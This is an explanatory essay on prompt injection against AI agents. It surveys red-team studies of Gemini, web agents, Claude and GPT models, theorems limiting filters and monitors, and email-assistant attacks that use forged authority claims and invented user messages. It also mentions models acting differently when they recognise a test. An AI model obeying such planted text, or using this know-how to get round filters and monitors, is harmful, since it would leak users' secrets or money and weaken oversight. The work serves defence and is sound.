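*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its own models. In each simulated conversation, the user mentions a secret, such as a passport number, then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that sends the attacker the secret.

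The attacker cannot see the victim's conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The researchers optimised texts on one set of conversations and tested the best ones on another. Their success rates are therefore for a single attempt per victim, made after hundreds, thousands or sometimes more than 100,000 practice attempts on the same model.

Gemini 2.0 without defences was easy to attack. In every scenario, at least one method produced a text that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

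Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a safe response. The table shows the results for Gemini's smaller "Flash" models. The last two rows give the rates for the most successful of three methods.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old texts, optimised against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New text in an email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New text in a calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |

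Each search for a new text to use against Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested it with only the old texts. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the model resisted attacks better in the email scenario.

Training also had clear benefits. It cut the success rate of one search method, which builds strings of random-looking tokens, from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. When the researchers also put a warning against revealing private information after the untrusted text, the strongest method's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But such a warning could stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a hotel when the user asks it to. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra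 tool call. They tested the models alone, whereas Google's products add further safeguards.

An adaptive search does not always find the best attack. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attack methods, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, texts optimised against the undefended model worked better than texts optimised against the defended one. They think some defences make it harder to search for an attack without making the model safer. A thorough test therefore has to include attacks optimised against the undefended model as well as adaptive ones.

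### Web agents in November 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that click and type on websites. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a sign-in notice, whose buttons led to a harmful destination. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the final harmful step, such as typing into a fake login page, before the defence raised an alarm.

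The adaptive attacker could test up to 10 versions of each page against the defended agent. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times. The attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87% of runs across 10 defences for screenshot agents, and 91.99% across 11 defences for the other agents.

These averages are weak evidence about adaptation, because most of the defences hardly worked even against the fixed pages. With no defence, the fixed pages succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs. Adaptation mattered where a defence had been working. For agents with the list of buttons, SnapGuard, a guard that looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the success rate to 15.9% on the fixed pages, but the rate was 80.6% on adapted pages.

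Zhang and colleagues also retrained another guard on their attack pages. The retrained guard stopped every attack on the fixed pages but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 77% for the other agents. The researchers do not report a new adaptive search against it, so its perfect score applies only to the kind of page it was trained on.

All of these agents used a small open model with 8 billion parameters, so the rates do not carry over to the leading companies' agents. But the adapted pages also worked without further changes on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. This matters for any agent, because an attacker may be able to develop an attack on one model and then use it against another.

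### Developers' own figures

Anthropic publishes more detailed rates for its models than most developers do. The figures below come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that runs prompt-injection tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
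|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Programming in a restricted setting | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

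If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would have grown to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist attack much better than others. Nobody could have calculated the 63% from the single-attempt rate, so developers have to measure success over many attempts directly. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. For Opus 4.6, it was zero in one kind of work and 78.6% in another.

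Anthropic's attacker also failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. If those are a random sample of the scenarios that matter, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share in which this attacker would succeed. It gives no bound for a better attacker. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection during programming, computer use and browsing. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

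Much of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without these safeguards and 0.5% with them. In both cases, the model reasoned before acting. The attacker was adaptive, so this test is stronger evidence for the safeguards than one using old attacks would be.

Attack success rates from different tests do not form a trend. In 2025, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone in a browser, about a quarter of the later figure for Opus 4.8. Newer models did better than older ones within the 2026 test, so the later figure is probably higher because that test was harder.

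It also matters whether a success rate counts attempts or environments. In the 2025 test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker could have broken into as few as 1.4% of the environments, if every attempt in those succeeded, or into all of them, if each had one or two successes.

OpenAI has published less about adaptive attacks. VentureBeat reports that the company tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on one kind of tool and only with known attacks. The model scored 0.963 out of 1 for robustness, down from its predecessor's 0.998. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks through the chat, but failed more often against attacks through tools and external content.

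Test results may also misrepresent ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of the behavioural-audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. These audits covered general behaviour, and the size and direction of any effect on prompt-injection rates remain unknown.

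### Two judgements that the problem may be permanent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) accompanied a security update for the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that could test each attack on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it found, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people.

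The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar judgement that month. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, points out that language models, unlike databases, do not separate instructions from data. He considers it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

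Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its special privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly by using ordinary programs to limit what the system can do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

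OpenAI's admission carries some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest in reassuring its users. But both statements are expert judgements about current technology, and neither includes a proof. Opus 5's zero result in browser tests seven months later does not refute them, since a model can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one that nobody has discovered.

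### What lower success rates achieve

Even if successful attacks always exist, making them rarer and more expensive can reduce the harm. OpenAI defends its approach on these grounds. Email and bank cards remain usable despite continuing spam and fraud because most attempts fail and most losses are small.

A fraudster profits on average if *pV* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, *V* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost of each attempt. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and gains $3 if it succeeds, the amount requested in the false software documentation. With a success rate of 10%, each attempt brings in 30 cents on average. If better training lowers the rate to 0.5%, each attempt brings in 1.5 cents on average, and the fraudster loses money.

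In the invoice campaign of October 2026, fraudsters requested about $88,000. If the company pays whenever the agent forwards the invoice, an attempt with a 0.5% chance of success is still worth $440. If each attempt costs 2 cents, the success rate would have to fall below one in 4.4 million to make attempts unprofitable. By the rule of three, showing such a rate would take more than 13 million test runs without a successful attack, even if fraudsters never adapted. Reducing the success rate therefore deters petty fraud long before it deters theft on this scale.

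An attacker has to find a text that succeeds. Shi and colleagues expect several defences together to increase the work an attack takes and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. But an attacker can reuse a successful text on many victims, which reduces the work per victim. Developers can shorten the time each text works by finding such texts and training against them quickly.

Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. David C recommends that companies record failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and may reveal themselves in the process. This works if they practise on the company's own agent, but if they practise on a copy of the model or a similar one, the first email the company receives may succeed.

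Total harm depends as much on the number of attempts as on the success rate. If the success rate falls to a tenth of what it was but attackers send 20 times as many emails, the number of successful attacks doubles. A developer's test measures only the rate, so it cannot show whether users are losing less money.

The comparison with fraud also holds only if the damage can be reversed. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but a confidential file can't be made secret again once a stranger has read it. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6 all failed. If those attempts were a random sample of all future attempts, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could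 do irreversible damage.

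## Limits from computability and cryptography

OpenAI and David C based their judgements about prompt injection on experience, while other researchers have proved theorems about what no filter can do. Most of these theorems come from computability theory, the study of which questions computer programs can answer, and mainly concern outputs, meaning the texts a model writes and the actions an agent takes. A separate theorem from cryptography concerns inputs. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, which real agents often do not meet.

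### Decidable and undecidable questions

A yes-or-no question about a family of cases is decidable if some program always finishes and answers correctly in every case. "Is this number even?" is decidable because a program can check the last digit. The idea matters only for infinite families. For a single case, such as whether 7 is even, a program that always prints "no" is enough.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. This problem asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program called Predictor always answered correctly. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that works as follows:

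1. Contrary gives Predictor a copy of Contrary's own code.
2. If Predictor answers "finishes", Contrary runs forever.
3. If Predictor answers "runs forever", Contrary finishes at once.

Predictor is wrong about Contrary either way, so no such Predictor can exist.

Half of the halting problem is easy, because anyone who runs a program that finishes will eventually see it finish. But waiting never shows that a program will run forever, since one that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow.

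Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever sends an email, though a simple search can find whether its code contains the word "send", because that is a property of its text.

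The proof turns any checker of behaviour into a way to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever sends an email. To find out whether some program A finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs A in isolation, so that A cannot send an email itself, and then sends one. The new program sends an email exactly when A finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether A finishes. No program can determine this for every A, so the checker cannot exist.

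*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. Searches have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸. To justify calling this program safe, a checker would have to prove the conjecture.

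### The first application to language models

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to the inputs and outputs of language models. These texts can contain programs, and a company may want to block any program that is malware. Whether a program is malware depends on its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no filter can judge every program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

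A second result applies to outputs of limited length, but not to inputs. It assumes that a model can write its answer in any reversible code a user describes, and that the user may know how to decode it. A filter must then block coded versions of a forbidden text as well as the text itself, but any harmless text could be such a coded version. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

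This conclusion depends on counting every possible code, including one in which "good morning" stands for a full set of instructions for making a weapon. Such a code has to contain the instructions, so anyone who has the code already has them. The argument is stronger for short, general methods of encryption. A company could avoid the problem by allowing only texts it has approved in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that this makes the model much less useful.

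### When a perfect guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show exactly when a perfect output filter can exist. They treat a language model as a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and always returns a finite text. They call the model "full" if it can produce every finite text, given a suitable prompt and random choices. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard reads the prompt and the output, then blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

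Their main theorem is that a full model can have an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts.

One direction is simple. If a program can decide whether a text is forbidden, the guard can run that program and block accordingly.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a given text is forbidden, a program can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that text. The search always ends because the model is full. The program then runs the guard on the text and the prompt it found, and the verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This works for every text, so the policy is decidable.

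Any guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only 50, a programmer could add a list of 50 corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors.

A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted text must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones. Randomness does not help, because every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some text.

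Everything then depends on the policy:

| Forbidden texts | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a given list | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers, using addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that ever perform a certain action | No |
| Programs that perform that action within a million steps | Yes, by running them for a million steps |
| Messages that lead an ideal recipient to a harmful action | No |

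The ideal recipient in the last row runs any program it receives, perfectly and with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that an agent does not become such a recipient just by reading documents, and that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

The table omits a rule against fraudulent invoices because nobody has defined that rule as a set of texts. The same invoice can be honest from one sender and fraudulent from another. For rules of this kind, a guard's designer has no defined set of texts to check inputs against, so the question of decidability does not yet arise.

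### Why actions are easier to check

A runtime monitor checks each action before it happens and can stop it. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors. In their theorem, the policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and adding actions to a forbidden sequence never makes it permitted. An exact monitor stops a program exactly when its next action would make its sequence forbidden. Such a monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden.

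This condition is often easy to meet. In the case of the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a guard that reads the code has to predict whether the search will ever succeed. A monitor can let the search run and stop the program if it is about to perform the forbidden action, so it only has to recognise that action.

A rule could allow the bookkeeper's agent to forward mail only to addresses on an approved list. A monitor can enforce this rule exactly by comparing each address with the list, without interpreting the email or the agent's reason for forwarding it. Amer and colleagues note that the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop it, and that someone must specify the harmful actions beforehand.

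Monitors lose this advantage when a rule concerns the meaning of a text. If an agent must never send a false statement about whole numbers, the monitor has to decide whether each statement is false before the agent sends it, which is the same undecidable question that the guard cannot always answer. Similarly, a monitor cannot always recognise a harmful program when the agent saves it to a file. If the monitor also watches the computer that later runs the file, it can still stop the harmful action there.

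Some rules about behaviour are also out of reach. Pérez-Acle compares three:

- The program never performs a forbidden action. A record of the run up to that action proves a violation.
- The program eventually answers every request. No finite record proves a violation, because a late answer may still come.
- The program publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. This rule compares two runs, and if one report is shorter so far, the rest may still follow.

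A checker can eventually confirm every violation of the first rule, but it cannot confirm every safe program. For the other two rules, it can do neither. A deadline makes the second rule much easier to check, since a missed deadline can be observed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies which rules monitors can enforce on agents that use tools.

### Real systems are finite

Every deployed model stops at some maximum length, so it is not full and the main theorem of Amer and colleagues does not apply to it. Its possible outputs form a finite set. Any policy on a finite set is decidable, because there is a table of the right verdicts in which a program could look up each text.

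A guard for texts up to a fixed length could be a table listing the correct verdict for every text, but someone would have to fill it in. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single program can produce a correct guard for whatever length limit it is given. Even for a decidable policy, a complete table would be too large to build, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

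A similar limit applies to checking what a program does within a fixed time. A checker can find out whether a program performs a forbidden action within a million steps by running it for a million steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a variant of Contrary that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction comes well before the time limit, the program still has time to make it wrong. A much faster checker must therefore sometimes make mistakes or give no answer.

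*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the same ideas to agents that run programs as tools. In its basic example, an agent asks a computer to run one program, waits for it to finish, and only then requests a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will make the dangerous request means solving the halting problem, and all the difficulty comes from the tool because the agent itself is trivial.

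A list of approved tools doesn't remove the problem if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because a dangerous program can then reach the interpreter as data.

If the harness limits the agent's memory, the size of each tool's result and the time each tool may take, it becomes decidable whether the agent will ever request a program from a checkable list of dangerous ones. Franco and Gershenson show that this question is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

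Finite limits therefore make checking an agent possible in principle, but it may take too much computation to be practical. These computational requirements are for the worst case, and a particular agent may be much easier to check.

### Infinitely many errors may never matter

The theorem on guards concerns how many texts a guard gets wrong, not how often those texts occur. For example, a guard that errs only on texts longer than a billion tokens makes infinitely many errors, but no user will ever see one.

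Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts with arbitrarily low probability. Given a finite set of texts that covers, say, 99.99% of the probability, the guard passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else, so it blocks a permitted text at most 0.01% of the time. Undecidability therefore does not force a high error rate, but this result does not help anyone build the guard, because someone still has to know which texts in the set are permitted.

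Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs to measure directly how often hard cases arise. Running a program for a short time usually gave the right answer about its safety. The hard cases were programs written to defeat the checker. One of them searches for a proof that it is safe and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A reliable checker can never certify this program, so the program never finds a proof and is therefore safe. The checker's failure to approve it does no practical harm, because nobody needs to run such a program.

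For attackers, who do not choose texts at random, Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss per use that holds however low the average error rate is. They multiply the share of uses that come from attackers by the attackers' success rate and by the smallest loss from a success. If 1% of uses come from attackers, 5% of those attacks succeed and each success costs at least $88,000, the average loss is at least

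0.01 × 0.05 × $88,000 = $44 per use

This formula also holds for decidable policies. The loss comes from attackers who find the guard's errors, and no one can locate those errors from undecidability alone. The guards in Nasr and Carlini's tests failed on ordinary-looking workplace notes that had nothing to do with the halting problem.

### One program instead of all programs

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out verifying a particular program. People can choose or write a program that suits verification, and then look for a proof about that program alone.

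The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can compromise everything else on the computer. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as their specification says. People guided the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

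Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel to make the proof manageable. For example, it mostly ignores interruptions from hardware devices while it is working, and it lets programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory. They had to assume that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler (which translates source code into instructions for the processor) were correct. Later proofs for some versions of the kernel also cover the translated instructions, which removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct.

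The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in the unverified parts, including the code that starts the system. Since both kinds of code come from the same project, this is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

seL4 also shows that a universal guarantee can cover hostile input. Programs running on top of the kernel may be malicious and may make any requests they like. The kernel still prevents them from changing data without permission, provided the system is set up correctly. The proof can cover all these requests because the rule concerns access to memory and not the meaning of what is stored there.

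The harness of a language-model agent could be written in the same way, but the model inside it is much harder to verify. Its billions of parameters come from training, and nobody has arranged them to make a proof easier. There is also no full specification of how the model should respond to an email. Neither obstacle follows from Rice's theorem, so the theorem is a poor explanation of why nobody has verified a large language model.

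### Building from parts already proved safe

Engineers could avoid the problem of verifying arbitrary programs by building only systems that come with a proof, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They first use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always meets a given standard. Their method instead starts with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it. Engineers can build infinitely many different systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

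The clearest example is the property of always finishing. One layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications. A finite stack of such layers therefore always finishes too.

An agent runs the model in a loop, so it may no longer be guaranteed to stop. A counter restores that guarantee by ending the loop after a set number of rounds. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that always stops is not necessarily safe, but its safety is decidable. They want the limit to be small enough for a check to be feasible and give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example. That figure is optimistic, because a computer performing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to complete 2⁸⁰ steps.

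They also propose adding a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless standard reply. Every output of the combined system then satisfies the judge, whatever the model writes. The theorem of Amer and colleagues implies that an exact judge of everything a full model can write exists only if the standard is decidable. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. The judge for the bookkeeper's agent would still have to solve the original problem of recognising a genuine invoice.

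Franco and Gershenson argue that building a system from safe agents does not make the system safe, because agents that are safe separately can behave unsafely as a group. For example, suppose one agent can read private files but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read private files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can if the first can send messages to the second.

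The two positions are compatible. Melo and colleagues require a proof that each way of combining parts preserves the property in question. If every layer in a stack always finishes, the stack does too, but two agents that never leak a file on their own may leak one when connected. To rule that out, an engineer has to prove something about the connection, such as that no private data can pass through it.

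### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model to catch hostile prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter works. Unlike the results from computability theory, this theorem holds even for programs with limited running time, but it depends on an unproved cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

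#### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which making a puzzle is fast but solving it takes a long series of steps that cannot be split among computers.

In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker chooses two primes and publishes their product, *n*. The solver starts with a given number and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help.

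A toy version uses the primes 7 and 11, so *n* is 77. If the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The answer is 16. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut:

1. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024.
2. The maker divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keeps the remainder, 4.
3. The maker calculates 2⁴ = 16.

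In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and *t* is very large, so the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work. The puzzle relies on the assumption that solvers cannot find a shortcut of their own. Nobody has proved this, but *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) describes the assumption as well established. A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, but cryptographers have designed others that may resist such an attack.

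#### The structure of the proof

Ball and colleagues start with any source of varied, harmless prompts. They then construct a source of hostile prompts and a model that obeys them. The argument has four steps:

1. Writing a harmless prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally natural words to use. Together, these choices amount to a string of random digits.
2. The hostile source replaces these digits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone who has not solved the puzzle, the digits still look random, so the prompts look just like harmless ones.
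3. The constructed model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. Suppose a filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It would then have learned something about the locked message too early, which contradicts the assumption about time-lock puzzles.

Therefore, no filter much faster than the model can separate hostile prompts from harmless ones. The theorem covers filters that can use the model's answers during training but lack full access to its internal workings when deployed.

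#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. It solves a puzzle hidden in every suitable prompt, even without visible instructions to do so. An ordinary model would need readable instructions to solve the puzzle, and a filter could look for those. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. This is a reason not to promise that a fast filter will work for every model, but it is not evidence that filters fail on a given one.

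A dishonest developer could build a model that shares a secret key with an attacker. For this case, Ball and colleagues extend the theorem to filters that run longer than the model, using a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles. A company that does not trust its model's supplier therefore cannot rely on an external filter alone.

They also prove a separate theorem about filters on outputs:

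| | Filter on prompts | Filter on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof constructs | A model and a source of hostile prompts | A model and a standard of harm |
| Which filters fail | Those much faster than the model | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model |

In the theorem about outputs, a text counts as harmful because of a message locked inside it, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard of harm. The theorem covers more filters, but its setting is less like ordinary use. A company that wants to block passwords or known malicious code can write down at least part of its standard and check outputs against it.

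The main theorem does not cover a prompt filter as powerful as the model, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a filter would still use the untrusted model. One reason might be that the filter is a model of similar size that is more trustworthy but less skilled at the task. Running both would roughly double the computing cost, which a company might accept for an agent that makes payments.

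## Limits from what the agent can observe

A filter as powerful as the model can solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt. But even with unlimited computing power, it can't determine whether a manager approved a payment if everything it can check looks the same either way.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent may pay any invoice that Maria, the head of department, has approved. An email arrives from a colleague's address with an invoice for $4,000 and the sentence "Maria approved this on Tuesday." Maria may have agreed to it in the corridor and the colleague is passing that on, or a fraudster may have taken over the colleague's mailbox and written the same email. The agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second, but it receives the same text in both.

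### A theorem about identical situations

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a limit for cases like this. The agent's observation is everything available to it when it decides, including the conversation, its memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks. A policy is a rule that gives a probability of acting for each observation.

The theorem concerns two situations that produce the same observation. The action is right in one and wrong in the other, and an attacker can bring about the second. For every policy,

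chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate request = 1

The proof takes two lines:

1. The observation is the same in both situations, so the policy acts with the same probability *p* in both.
2. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*, which add up to 1.

If the agent can't distinguish a fraudster's email from Maria's real approval, either its probability of paying the fraudster or its probability of blocking Maria's approval must be at least 50%. An agent that always pays will pay the fraudster, and one that never pays will block Maria's approval. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent pays 10% of the time, it blocks 90% of genuine approvals, and a fraudster who sends 20 such emails still has an 88% chance of being paid at least once.

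Nothing in the proof depends on language models, so neither better training nor longer reasoning can change the result.

The theorem does not make attacks inevitable, because an agent that never acts on such emails never falls for this one. How much the company loses by this depends on how many genuine approvals arrive in the same form. If Maria enters almost all her approvals in the accounts system, the company loses little by ignoring the rest.

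### When such a pair exists

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem is conditional. It does not show that every deployment contains a pair of indistinguishable situations. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which rule decides whether the action is right.

For example, suppose only Maria can write to the company's record of approvals, and the agent reads that record before it pays. A genuine approval now comes with an entry and a forged one does not, so the agent's observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to this pair. A digital signature from Maria or a phone call to her would have the same effect.

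Each of these checks settles one claim. A signature shows that someone used Maria's key, but not that the supplier told her the truth about the goods. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that attackers can invent an open-ended range of circumstances, while any one check covers only some of them. An attacker may not even need to forge an approval, and could instead falsely write that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. An honest email could contain the same sentence, and then a quick reply would serve the user.

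They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This forecast is not part of the proof. A company can reduce the ambiguity by giving its agents access to more records.

### Detectors and false claims of authority

The same paper tests how current systems handle such claims. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it may flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this theory to actions. A forged approval misstates the conditions, because it falsely claims that the action was authorised.

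They built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair had the same body except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to act. In the other, it said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used typical prompt-injection language, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions.

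The researchers then ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on all 8,400 emails. They measured AUROC, which is how often a detector rated a random email with a false claim as more suspicious than a random neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

These scores show that a detector trained on the usual wording of injections can miss an attack that relies on a plausible lie. They do not demonstrate the theorem, because the emails in each pair differ. A detector trained on claims of authority could probably learn to flag such claims, but it would also flag the true ones.

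### Repeated attempts against an email assistant

In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user asked only for a task such as summarising the inbox, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. A second copy of the model wrote the attacks, and after each failure a judge model explained how the assistant had interpreted the claim of authority. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker could send three independent series of up to 15 emails.

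The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Emails from the paired collection, which nobody had adapted to the assistant, succeeded in 0.67%. The attacker often needed little feedback, since its first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

The most common successful trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. The assistant could recognise a sender's claim to have the user's permission as an outsider's claim, but it treated permission that appeared in what looked like the user's own words as an instruction from the user.

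The researchers also tried the most effective emails, unchanged, on other models. The emails succeeded in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. All three are older than the best models of late 2026. Outside researchers had already reported a similar attack on ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of the email used, which told the assistant that it had full authorisation to retrieve and process employee data. The email worked in half of the tests.

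The assistant could have avoided failing without contradicting the theorem. A harness has a record of which messages the user typed, and a mail program can search the user's sent folder for the quoted message, but the assistant in the experiment had no such check. It could also have avoided every attack by never sending anything when the user asked for a summary. The experiment did not measure how many genuine requests this rule would have blocked.

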